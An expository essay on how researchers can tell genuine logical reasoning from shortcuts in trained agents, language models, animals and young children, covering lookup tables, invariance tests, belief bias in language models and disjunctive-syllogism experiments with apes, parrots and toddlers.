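In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would seem intelligent without working anything out. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. Block held that its answers show only the programmers' intelligence.

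A similar machine could play argument games. If the refuter can choose among 10 challenges at each of 20 moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of challenges, and the table needs at least that many entries. At one byte per entry, it would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. An agent learning the table by playing a million games a second would need about three million years to play through every sequence once.

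Block's argument is about what is possible in principle, so the size of the table doesn't refute it. If such a machine could exist, even perfect behaviour in every possible game wouldn't prove that an agent reasons. But the table's size is still useful evidence about a particular trained agent, because the agent's memory is limited and the observer usually knows roughly how large that memory is.

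Suppose an agent has memorised replies to half of the 10²⁰ sequences and loses on the rest. If the experimenter picks sequences at random, the agent has only about a one in a million chance of winning 20 plays in a row. Success on random challenges is therefore good evidence that the agent can handle most of them. If it can't possibly store that many replies, some of its machinery must be serving many different cases. So behaviour and memory size together can show that there is some common cause of the kind Davies asks for, without showing what it is. (The challenges do need to be random. Human opponents tend to open in the same few ways, and a much smaller table would deal with those.)

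The same reasoning applies to the agents in bridge BoxWorld. With 20 colours available, a small board with four colours of key can be coloured in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways. Varying only the positions of the player and the two loose keys as well raises the number of boards above 5.5 billion, the number of steps for which Clift and colleagues trained their agents. An agent that wins on most new boards therefore can't have memorised every board.

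An animal or agent could still be using a compact shortcut, such as the one in Jiang and Zhai's test about a line of people. A line of 1,024 people can stand in more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ orders, so no table could list them, but the shortcut needs only one statement and very little memory. The shortcut would also count as tacit knowledge by Davies's test, because one mechanism produces all the answers.

### Whose strategy is it?

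In the 1970s, some American arcades let customers play tic-tac-toe against a live chicken. According to Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, the chickens seldom lost. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, famous for training animals with rewards, played several games against one and lost. One Las Vegas casino operator suggested a prize of $100,000 for anyone who won, and later reduced it to $10,000.

The chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed. Each peck made a computer program choose the next move, and after the last move the chicken got some grain. According to the manual, the customer could do no better than a tie because the chicken always went first and electronic circuitry chose its moves.

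Someone who saw only the moves would correctly conclude that something was playing an excellent strategy, but might wrongly attribute it to the chicken. If the program played badly, the chicken would start losing even though it pecked as before, whereas using a different chicken with the same program wouldn't change the results. The strategy therefore belongs to the program, because the program makes the choice of move depend on the position.

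An observer has to ask the same question about everything surrounding a trained agent. The agent may do little more than the chicken did if it passes each puzzle to a separate theorem-proving program, or if its environment blocks every bad move.

Where a strategy came from is a separate question from what chooses the moves. Someone who learned chess from a book still chooses her own moves, so we credit the play to her. The designers of BoxWorld wrote the rules and set the rewards but never chose a move for the agent, so it would be odd to call its strategy theirs. Block's machine is a harder case because, although the table selects each reply, as the circuitry did for the chicken, every entry records a judgement that a programmer had already made.

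Halina argues that instinct and learned associations can support flexible behaviour in complicated ways. She rejects the view, which she introduces with the chicken, that some animals are intelligent and the rest are simple machines that rely on tricks. A chicken that only pecks at a light has no strategy for tic-tac-toe, but we can infer little from this about how well it would do at a task where its own choices mattered.

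### Is performance all that matters?

Some researchers prefer to judge agents by how well they do, not by what happens inside them. In 2019 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, suggested that sufficiently advanced agents would probably learn from logic as well as from experience. He compared logic to prediction. Practice at predicting what it will see helps an agent get reward, which is what it ultimately needs, and practice at reasoning might help in the same way.

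Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, was not convinced. She prefers to start from the properties an agent should have, because she thinks we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but ought to be able to say what an intelligent agent is. She often uses a limit on regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got by acting as well as possible. This definition doesn't refer to prediction or logic. Kosoy could see how prediction helps an agent do well, but not how logic does, though she said she would be interested to be proved wrong.

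Kosoy's approach has the advantage of treating animals, networks and lookup tables alike, and it doesn't penalise an agent for succeeding in an unfamiliar way. It also allows for internal structure. She pointed out that the algorithms she used to prove limits on regret contain models of the world, although the limits themselves don't require any.

Two agents with the same score so far may act very differently in untested situations, and knowing how each one works can help predict what it will do. Performance can also include how quickly an agent learns. Demski said that if he saw an agent quickly pick up a game like chess, he would suspect it was learning from imagined games. Kosoy replied that an agent still needs training to find out the rules. Demski agreed, but he had in mind an agent with enough experience to know the rules but not enough to have learned good play by trial and error.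 If such an agent played well, it would have to find its good moves some other way, and an obvious possibility is that it works them out.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals with many steps, an experimenter can work out a world model from its choices alone. By a world model they mean an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each possible next state is.

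Suppose an experimenter wants to know the fixed probability that a certain door opens when pushed. The experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals, both of which involve pushing the door 20 times. For the first, the agent has to press the left button before pushing, and the door has to open at most 5 times. For the second, it has to press the right button before pushing, and the door has to open more than 5 times. A competent agent will choose the goal that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter then replaces 5 with 6, 7 and so on. If the agent presses the right button when the number is 6 and the left button when it is 7, the experimenter can infer, without seeing the door, that it opens on about 35 per cent of pushes.

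Richens and colleagues give a limit on the error of this method. Let P be the true probability, n the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is one half and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues proved that an experimenter may learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

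They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that they can't fully see. The experimenter can recover the probabilities even in a world where every state looks the same and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. For the goals in the proof, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action, and the experimenter gets all the information from that first action.

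None of this shows that the agent uses a model to work anything out. Richens and colleagues say they have proved the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem covers any policy that performs well enough, including a lookup table. A table in Block's style that listed the correct button for every pair of goals would let the experimenter calculate how often the door opens. The experimenter would be doing the calculation, just as the observer turned the moves in BoxWorld into a proof.

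The theorem does rule out an agent that succeeds at all these goals while its choices carry no information about how the world works. It also suggests testing for inference by giving an agent many choices between two goals and seeing what makes it switch. For example, an experimenter could vary whether the agent's evidence rules out one hiding place or only makes it less likely, and offer a safe reward as the alternative to searching the other place. An agent that is sensitive to the difference should give up a larger safe reward when the evidence is conclusive. This would show that its choices depend on what follows from the evidence, but a large enough lookup table could produce the same choices. The test would be harder to run with an animal, because nobody can simply tell a dog which two goals are on offer.

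## How can a logical rule be told from a rule about one domain?

In the puzzle bridge BoxWorld, opening one box, the bridge, puts the goal out of reach. An observer who has worked out the rule behind an agent's success in this puzzle still has to decide whether it is a rule of logic or a rule about BoxWorld. Clift and colleagues want logical rules to be independent of the game's particulars, but they don't say how to tell which features of a game are particulars. Philosophers have worked for much longer on a similar problem, how to tell logical words from other words.

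"If Socrates is human and mortal, then he is mortal" and "if Socrates is orange, then he is coloured" are both certainly true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) points out, only the first usually counts as a truth of logic. It stays true whatever we put in place of "Socrates", "human" and "mortal", as long as we keep "if" and "and". The second can become false if we replace "orange" with "tall". Logicians call the words we have to keep logical constants. Nearly everyone includes "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", and leaves out "red" and "taller". People agree much less about "is identical to", "it has always been the case that" and "there are infinitely many".

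### What makes a word logical?

One answer is that logical words are topic-neutral. Gilbert Ryle suggested that a foreigner who understands only the topic-neutral words in an English paragraph should have no clue what the paragraph is about. But even "because" is a clue that the paragraph contains explanations, and "a few" is a clue that it concerns things one can count. Arithmetic is also hard to classify, because it applies to every topic but seems to have its own topic, numbers.

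The logician Alfred Tarski proposed something more exact, which is that logical notions do not distinguish one object from another. A permutation p of a collection swaps its objects around, so that each object goes to one place and no two go to the same place. Let X be any set of objects from the collection, and p(X) the set that X becomes after the swap. A notion Q that applies to sets is invariant if, for every X and every p,

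Q is true of X exactly when Q is true of p(X).

"At least three boxes are open" is invariant because swapping boxes around can't change how many are open. "The red box is open" is not invariant, because the red box might be swapped with a blue one that is shut.

Tarski presented this as an extension of Felix Klein's work on geometry. Klein had distinguished geometries by the changes that leave their basic notions intact. Enlarging a triangle preserves its angles, which matter in Euclid's geometry. Bending it changes the angles but leaves it a closed loop, which is what matters in topology. Tarski allowed any exchange of objects, and counted a notion as logical if every such exchange leaves it unchanged.

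His criterion counts "every", "some" and "and" as logical and "red" as not logical, as expected. It also counts "there are infinitely many" as logical, which looks to some philosophers like mathematics. Solomon Feferman proposed a stricter criterion that excludes even "is identical to" and "exactly three". Denis Bonnay's includes "exactly three" but excludes the larger infinities. All three criteria are mathematically precise, so the disagreement is about which one captures what people care about in logic.

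Some odd words also pass the test of swapping objects within one collection. One is Vann McGee's "wombat disjunction", which means "or" if there are wombats in the collection and "and" if there are not. McGee and Gila Sher therefore also required a logical word to behave alike in different collections of the same size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logical Constants*, this requirement still permits a word that means "or" in collections of some sizes and "and" in others. Feferman objected that a logical word's behaviour in one collection should connect naturally with its behaviour in another. An agent's rule has the same defect if the agent eliminates alternatives correctly at junctions with up to ten roads but takes the first road at larger ones.

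A more serious problem for anyone judging by behaviour is that a word can pass Tarski's test and still depend on knowledge of one domain. Suppose a language has a word that means "it is not the case that ..., and there are no male widows". Since there can't be male widows, sentences with this word are true in exactly the same cases as sentences with "not", so the word passes the test. But nobody could understand it without knowing about marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that invariance is at best a necessary condition, because it concerns what a word does and not what it means. An observer who has only an agent's choices also sees only what the word does, and so could never tell a user of this word from a user of "not".

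Some philosophers instead call a word logical if someone can grasp it just by learning which inferences it permits. For "and", these are inferring "A and B" from A and B separately, and inferring each of A and B from "A and B". This test excludes the word about widows. But not every set of rules gives a word a sensible meaning. Arthur Prior made up the word "tonk", which lets one infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so anything follows from anything.

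### Three senses of "formal"

The philosopher John MacFarlane has argued that people confuse three ideas when they call logic formal. The first is that its laws apply to all thought, whatever the subject. The rules of chess, unlike advice about endgames with two rooks, apply to every game in this way. The second, which Tarski proposed, is that logic does not depend on which object is which. The third is that logic has no content and does not describe the world.

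A principle can be formal in one sense but not in another. Suppose the universe happens to contain at most n objects, for some finite n. The sentence "there are at most n objects" passes Tarski's test, since it only involves counting. But it is just a fact about the universe, and someone who imagines a larger universe is not thinking illogically.

Some philosophers still hope to find the true boundary of logic. Others think there isn't one, because logicians study good arguments in general and the list of logical words only records which arguments they have classified so far. A third view is that "logical", like "game", is a useful word with no strict definition. In 1936 Tarski thought it quite possible that whether one statement follows from another would turn out to depend on which words we choose to keep fixed. In that case, "Chicago is north of New Orleans, so New Orleans is south of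 Chicago" is valid if we keep "north" and "south" fixed, but not otherwise.

The relative view suits an experimenter, who already has to choose what to keep fixed. It replaces the question of whether a rule is logical with the question of which changes the rule holds under, which an experiment can answer.

### The renaming test

The simplest such experiment is to exchange the things that shouldn't matter and see whether the agent does equally well. In BoxWorld these are the colours. If f(s) is the agent's move on board s, and p swaps the colours around, a rule that is independent of colour satisfies f(p(s)) = f(s) for every board and every swap. (The moves are up, down, left and right. If the agent instead named the box to open, its answer should change colour along with the board.)

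Failing this test would show that the agent's rule depends on particular colours, but passing it would show very little in this case, because Clift and colleagues chose the colours of each board at random from the same set of 20. Every recoloured version of a board was as likely to appear in training as the original, so an agent that had learned to avoid red boxes would already have done badly in training.

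New colours would make a harder test. The 20 colours are 18 degrees apart on the colour wheel, and an experimenter could use the colours halfway between them. An agent might fail because it can't tell a new colour from its neighbours, so the experimenter should also time it on boards without a bridge. If it matches new keys to new locks on those boards as quickly as before, and goes wrong only when there is a bridge to avoid, then difficulty telling the colours apart doesn't explain its failures.

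### A rule that survives every recolouring

Even an agent that passed with entirely new colours might not be reasoning about which box is the bridge. Clift and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent can find the bridge by counting. At the start of a puzzle, it is the only box whose two colours each appear three times.

The small board from earlier has a loose red key and a loose blue key. Box 1 has a red lock and a green key inside, box 2 has a blue lock and a yellow key, and box 3, the bridge, has a red lock and a yellow key. The box with the Gem, which is the goal, has a green lock and a yellow lock. The colours appear as follows:

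| Colour | Loose keys | Locks | Keys in boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yellow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only box 3 has two colours that each appear three times. This is because the designers built the puzzles so that each colour on a path appears once as a key and once as a lock, and the bridge adds a third appearance to one colour on each path.

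Clift and colleagues note that counting to three is unreliable for an agent without memory, because colours disappear as the agent uses up keys. The agent can instead check whether each colour appears an odd number of times, including the keys it is carrying, which are visible on the screen. Opening an ordinary box removes a key and a lock of the same colour, so that colour's total falls by two, from three to one or from two to zero, and stays odd or even. The bridge is always the only ordinary box whose two colours both appear an odd number of times. An agent could follow this rule perfectly, on every board and in any colours, without considering what happens when it opens a box.

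In MacFarlane's terms, the counting rule is indifferent to which colour is which, but it does not apply to all thought. "Exactly three" even counts as logical by Tarski's criterion. The rule is specific to BoxWorld because it assumes that a box with two such colours must be the bridge.

To expose the rule, an experimenter has to change how the puzzles are built. Suppose the small board had a second loose blue key. Blue would then appear three times, and boxes 2 and 3 would both fit the description of the bridge, though only box 3 would ruin the puzzle. The source-and-sink strategy looks for the box that shares a lock colour with one box and a contents colour with another. It would still find box 3, since the spare key changes neither pair, but an agent that counts would have to guess. The experimenter should also put spare keys on boards without a bridge, to check that a third loose key doesn't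 confuse the agent for some other reason.

### Logic problems drawn in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran an experiment of this kind on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each problem listed some facts ("Alice is happy") and some rules ("if happy and clever, then sad"), and the network had to classify a further statement as following from them or not. The researchers drew the adjectives at random from a list of 150, and the meanings didn't affect the answers, so renaming was part of the design. They also set the weights of one BERT network by hand so that it solved every problem needing up to ten steps, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

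They drew problems in two ways. In the first, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out what followed. In the second, they first decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method could produce any problem of this type. They trained one network on each kind, and these are the percentages each got right on problems that needed six steps:

| Training problems | Tested on facts and rules first | Tested on answers first |
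|---|---|---|
| facts and rules first | 95.5 | 57.3 |
| answers first | 69.2 | 99.0 |

Training on both kinds together produced high scores on both, but a slight change to the second method lowered the score on six-step problems to 55.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The networks had learned to use cues, one of which was the number of rules. When a problem of the first kind had 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7 per cent of the time, because an extra rule can make new conclusions provable but can never make an old one unprovable. The cue therefore results from a fact about logic, but counting rules doesn't show whether a particular conclusion follows. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this cue from the training problems, the score of 57.3 rose to 68.1. They argue that removing all such cues is infeasible because cues combine. Balancing just one combination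 of three cues would have required drawing at least 55 times as many problems.

They conclude that the networks had not learned to reason. This seems right for the network trained on answers first, which got only 66.9 per cent on one-step problems of the other kind. It is less clear for the other network, which scored 96 per cent or more on the unfamiliar kind for problems of up to three steps. That network may have learned to chain a few rules together and relied on cues for longer problems.

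The scores are out of date, since they come from a small model trained only for this task. The method is still useful because it changes how the experimenter samples the problems but not the correct way to solve them.

### Content effects in people and language models

Recent tests of language models have concentrated instead on whether reasoning is independent of the reasoner's beliefs. People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Like the results of Wason's card task, this suggests that if logical reasoning had to be completely independent of content, much human reasoning would not qualify.

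Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the bias in ten language models. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. One valid example is "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats". (It assumes that there are canines. Modern logic doesn't make that assumption, so a model that rejects the argument may be following a different convention.)

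Their measure, the content effect, is the average of two differences in accuracy. For valid arguments, it is the accuracy with true conclusions minus the accuracy with false ones. For invalid arguments, it is the other way round. A score of 1 means that the model judges entirely by whether the conclusion is true, and 0 means that this makes no difference on average. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for two of the models:

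| Model and method | Valid, true conclusion | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, true conclusion | Invalid, false conclusion | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95.3 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 0.014 |

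Reasoning step by step nearly removed the effect in Qwen3-14B, and reduced it across the models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), however, reports significant belief bias in most of 14 models. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models prompted to reason step by step and ignore plausibility still often produced logical-looking steps towards the plausible conclusion. The 512-token limit on responses, a few hundred words, may have left too little room for the reasoning. The findings are also compatible, since an effect can shrink on average and still explain many of the remaining errors.

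A reasoner may struggle with a false conclusion because it contradicts a belief or merely because it is unfamiliar. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that can help distinguish these causes, using arguments that agree with common sense, contradict it or are nonsense. A reasoner whose only problem is unfamiliarity should also struggle with the nonsense arguments.

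One of the 2026 tasks in SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, tested for content effects using syllogisms in several languages. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the score rewards both high accuracy and a low content effect. The score has to include accuracy because a program that always answers "valid" has a content effect of zero.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on one part of the task with a system that uses fixed text patterns and a language model to extract the form of each syllogism, then looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The table is independent of content, but it has no entry for "A or B; not A; so B". A rule can apply to every subject and still cover only a tiny part of logic. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reports much smaller content effects after rewriting the syllogisms in a standard form.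 In both cases, much of the independence from content comes from the system that the programmers built around the language model, so the results are not evidence that the model would ignore content by itself.

Good reasoning sometimes depends on content. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) gives the example of inferring that an animal has four legs because it is a cat, which is a good inference because of what cats are. An agent that reasoned only from form would miss this inference and most others that a sensible animal can make. Adding the premise that the cat has lost a leg spoils the inference, whereas no added premise can spoil a logically valid argument. The essay argues that logical words such as "if" let people state and criticise inferences they were already making.

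### Independence as a matter of degree

Clift and colleagues let rules be more or less logical, so they don't require complete independence. William Lycan similarly suggested that topic neutrality comes in degrees. He ranked "and" and "or" as the most neutral words, followed by "every" and "some", then words for time and possibility, then words for knowledge. A graded distinction is more realistic than a sharp boundary, and it allows for human reasoning, which depends partly on content.

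But there is no single scale for how independent a rule is of its domain. The counting rule works in any colours but fails when there is a spare blue key. Another agent might plan correctly with any number of spare keys, but only in the 20 colours it knows. Listing the changes under which an agent's rule still works is more informative than giving it one score.

The source-and-sink strategy also depends on how the puzzles are built. Suppose the small board had a fourth box, with a green key inside and a purple lock that no key fits. Boxes 1 and 4 would then share a contents colour, and an agent using the strategy would identify box 1 as the bridge from one set of pairs and box 3 from another. The premise that one box in every such pair is a bridge would be false, but the inference from "box 1 or box 3" and "not box 1" to "box 3" would still be valid.

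An experimenter could therefore let an agent learn the new facts and see how much else it has to relearn. Suppose the agent learns from a few simple boards that boxes nobody can open don't matter. If its way of combining pairs is separate from its knowledge of BoxWorld, it should find the bridge on complicated boards without further training. An agent that had learned the two as a single habit would have to learn those boards again.

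## Do animals infer B from 'A or B' and 'not A'?

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a problem with the same form as a disjunctive syllogism. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups behind a screen, so that the ape couldn't see which. The experimenter removed the screen, showed the ape that one cup was empty, and let it choose. Many of the apes immediately chose the other cup.

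*The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) lists baboons, capuchin monkeys, lemurs, dogs, ravens, crows and grey parrots among the other animals that have passed this test. In many species only some individuals pass, and some animals need a lot of training first. Mody and Carey also tried a version with buckets and a ball on 24 children aged 23 months. In four trials each, the children chose the right bucket 78.5 per cent of the time. On the first trial, before they could have learned anything from the test, 17 of the 24 chose correctly. If all 24 had guessed, they would have done at least that well about 3 per cent of the time.

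### Passing without making the inference

Suppose A is "the food is in the left cup" and B is "the food is in the right cup". An animal that sees the left cup is empty could choose the right cup by inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". It could also choose the right cup by avoiding the one it saw was empty, even if it doesn't expect to find food in the other.

Mody and Carey describe a possibility between these two. The animal may treat each cup as a place where food might be, without connecting them. When it sees that the left cup is empty, it rules that cup out but becomes no more confident that the right cup holds food. It looks in the right cup because food might be there, whereas an animal that had made the inference would now expect to find it.

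Some animals do more than avoid a cup they have seen is empty. In one test, an ape watches apple go into one cup and banana into the other. The experimenter removes one food without letting the ape see which cup it came from, then shows the ape the apple. Some apes and parrots reliably choose the cup with the banana, although they never saw that the other cup was empty. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023) add in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* that an animal might still just be avoiding the cup it has worked out must be empty.

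Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, describe another of Call's tests. The experimenter hid food in one of two cups while a third cup stayed untouched in full view. Apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair to the third cup after the experimenter removed the empty one, but had no preference after the experimenter removed the one with the food. Apes that only avoided empty cups would have had no preference in either case. The result also doesn't fit the idea that apes treat the two cups as unconnected, because then finding food in one would not make the other less attractive. But an ape could respond correctly to the removal of the food by keeping count, since it saw the only piece taken away.

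Mody and Carey looked for evidence that ruling out A changes what a subject thinks about B, and found little in earlier studies of animals. Call and Carpenter had hidden a reward in one of three tubes and let chimpanzees and 2.5-year-old children look inside before choosing. Subjects that happened to look into the two empty tubes first could have chosen the third without looking, but the chimpanzees did so only 14 per cent of the time and the children 5 per cent. Looking takes little effort, so a subject might check the third tube even if it already knew the reward was there. But in a version with two tubes, apes were about as likely to stop looking after seeing an empty tube as after trying a blocked one, which gave them no information. If seeing the empty tube had made them surer that the reward was in the other, they should have checked the other less often.

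Watson and colleagues tested dogs and children aged 4 to 6 in a situation close to the story of Chrysippus's dog. The dogs and children watched someone walk behind three screens and leave a reward behind one of them. After finding nothing behind the first two, the children moved faster towards the third, as one would expect if they had become surer of finding the reward there. The dogs slowed down, as if they were losing interest.

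### Four cups and two rewards

Mody and Carey test children with two pairs of cups. An experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D. A second adult then opens A, which is empty, and the child chooses one of the other cups. B must contain a sticker, while C and D each have a 50% chance of containing one. A child who only avoids the empty cup, or who thinks of each cup as a separate possibility, will choose B about a third of the time.

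Mody and Carey tested 24 children in each of four age groups. The children first had three training trials with three cups, in which one sticker went into a single cup and the other into one of a pair. These trials tested whether a child would choose a sure sticker when there was no cup to eliminate. Between them, the second adult took her own turns and explained why she was choosing the sure cup. Each child then had four test trials with four cups. The table gives the percentage of trials on which children chose the sure cup; random choice would give 33%.

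| Age | Three cups (training) | Four cups (test) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 47 | 36 |
| 3 years | 60 | 58 |
| 4 years | 71 | 64 |
| 5 years | 72 | 76 |

Only the youngest children failed to beat chance with four cups. They understood much of the task, since they almost never chose the empty cup and they beat chance with three cups. Mody and Carey suggest that these children may have had trouble with the concept "or" (children don't say the word until about the age of three), or may have struggled to keep two pairs of cups in mind. Across all ages, children showed no sign of learning the answer during the test, choosing the sure cup on 57 per cent of the first two test trials and 60 per cent of the last two.

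The older children could have chosen B without being certain of it, because it had become more likely than C or D. Mody and Carey reply that these children did about as well when they had to infer where a sticker was as when they saw it go into a single cup. This suggests that they trusted the inference about as much as what they had seen, though they were far from always choosing the sure cup in either case. A later preprint, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, supports the finding with a different game. In two experiments, 73 three-year-olds reliably distinguished a gumball machine that had to produce the gumball they wanted from one that only might.

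### Removing a reward instead

When an adult opens A, this also draws attention to that pair of cups, so a child might pick B just because it is next to A. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw therefore added trials in which the opened cup contained a sticker, which was then removed. If that cup is A, the child should then choose C or D, because B must be empty.

Engelmann and colleagues report that when the open cup was empty, even 2.5-year-olds chose the other cup in the pair on 72 per cent of trials. When the open cup had contained a sticker, 5-year-olds switched to the other pair on 98 per cent of trials, but 2.5-year-olds did so on only 54 per cent, less than the 67 per cent expected from random choice. In both conditions, therefore, the 2.5-year-olds chose from the pair they had just been watching more often than they would have by chance. This suggests that attention explains at least part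 of their 72 per cent success when the cup was empty.

A child who fails the new trials may still be able to make a disjunctive syllogism. The new trials test a different inference, from "A or B" and "A" to "not B". Because "or" in logic normally allows both to be true, the child also needs the premise that only one sticker went into the pair. The new trials are useful mainly because a child who always stays with the same pair will fail them.

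### Baboons and parrots

Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021), in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, concluded that monkeys can make the whole inference. They started with nine olive baboons in a zoo, and four passed the preliminary tests. Each baboon chose one of the four cups, saw whether it was empty, and then chose again from the remaining three. According to Jones and Call, when the first cup was empty, the group chose the other cup in its pair more often than chance, and so did three of the four baboons individually. But when those three found food on their first choice, they switched to the other pair exactly as often as expected by chance.

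The commentary *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?* takes this as a failure to understand that only one cup in each pair had food. It is still evidence of more than a habit of staying nearby. Jones and Call calculate that an animal that picks its first cup at random and then moves to an adjacent one will switch pairs only 25 per cent of the time. Choosing the partner cup 75 per cent of the time could look like inference when the first cup was empty, but such an animal would do the same after finding food. The baboons' next choice did depend on what they found in the first cup. They might have been following a rule such as "if the cup is empty, try the one beside it", which involves no expectation about what is there.

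One Grey parrot has done better. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) tested only Griffin, who had taken part in many earlier experiments. In a popular account for the bird-food company Lafeber, the laboratory rates his understanding of the task somewhat above that of 5-year-old children. It claims only that the data are consistent with his fully understanding "or" and "not". The laboratory also reports that when Griffin gambled and lost, he stopped gambling for a few trials, so his result on one trial affected his choices on the next few.

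Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the four-cup test with three more grey parrots to check whether success depended on Griffin's unusual experience. Lafeber reports that all three did at least as well as 5-year-old children in both the three-cup and four-cup tests. This makes it hard to argue that passing the tests requires human-like language. However, the parrots were all used to experiments, and any that outperformed children may have done so by paying closer attention to the cups.

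### What chimpanzees did with the same cups

Engelmann and colleagues preregistered their methods and gave the whole series of tests to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Sixteen chimpanzees took the two-cup test, with 12 trials each, and chose correctly 95 per cent of the time. Fourteen individually scored above chance and went on to three cups, where they chose the sure cup on only 51 per cent of trials.

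Thirteen chimpanzees continued to a test with four cups. After seeing an empty cup, they chose its partner on 48 per cent of trials. Engelmann and colleagues ran a control in which the four cups formed a single group, so seeing an empty cup gave the chimpanzees no reason to prefer any one of the others. In the control, they chose the corresponding cup on 29 per cent of trials. The experimenter touched every cup in both conditions, and the difference between 48 and 29 per cent is hard to explain if the chimpanzees were just choosing the cup beside the empty one. When the experimenter removed a reward instead, they switched to the other pair on 85 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent in the control.

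The chimpanzees therefore did better than animals that choose at random among the cups not known to be empty, but much worse than animals that always choose the best cup. The table compares their results with what three simple kinds of subject would do, in percentages of trials:

| Subject | Two cups: other cup | Three cups: sure cup | Four cups, one empty: its partner | Four cups, reward removed: other pair |
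|---|---|---|---|---|
| chooses at random among cups not known to be empty | 100 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| makes one guess for each reward | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| always chooses the cup most likely to have food | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Engelmann and colleagues' chimpanzees | 95 | 51 | 48 | 85 |

A chimpanzee that worked out the best cup on 22 per cent of trials and otherwise chose at random would also score 48 per cent after seeing an empty cup. But it would switch pairs only 74 per cent of the time after losing a reward, well below the actual 85. A mixture of reasoning and guessing could explain both results only if the chimpanzees reasoned more often after losing a reward than after seeing an empty cup.

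### One guess at a time

The second row of the table comes from Leahy and Carey's 2020 proposal that animals and young children may be unable to represent a possibility as a mere possibility. On this account, when such a subject sees food go into one of two cups, it imagines the food in one of them and treats this guess as a fact. If that cup turns out to be empty, it makes a new guess.

With four cups in two pairs, the subject guesses which cup in each pair holds food. When A turns out to be empty, it moves its guess to B if necessary, and then believes that there is food in B and in, say, C. Both seem equally good, so it chooses B half the time. If the experimenter removes the reward from the first pair, only the guess about the other pair remains, so the subject should nearly always switch to that pair. The chimpanzees' behaviour fits these predictions well.

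Leahy and Carey's theory fits young children less well. It predicts that 2.5-year-olds will choose the sure cup about half the time with four cups, but they chose it 36 per cent of the time in Mody and Carey's experiment and 72 per cent in Gautam and colleagues'. It also predicts that children will nearly always switch pairs after losing a sticker, but the youngest switched only 54 per cent of the time. Distraction might explain some of this, but the theory doesn't predict it.

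Infants may do better than the theory allows. Engelmann and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which 12-month-olds saw a dinosaur and a flower go into different hiding places. After the dinosaur appeared in one place, infants looked longer if a dinosaur also appeared in the other, as if they had expected the flower. But an infant who had guessed and then corrected the guess could react the same way. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020) argue that guessing would be too inaccurate to explain their later experiment, in which infants learned which of two objects someone preferred. If a first guess is right half the time, and a wrong one leads to another random guess, the final answer is right only 75 per cent of the time. The person's choices would then have seemed inconsistent, and earlier research had found that infants don't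 infer a preference from inconsistent choices.

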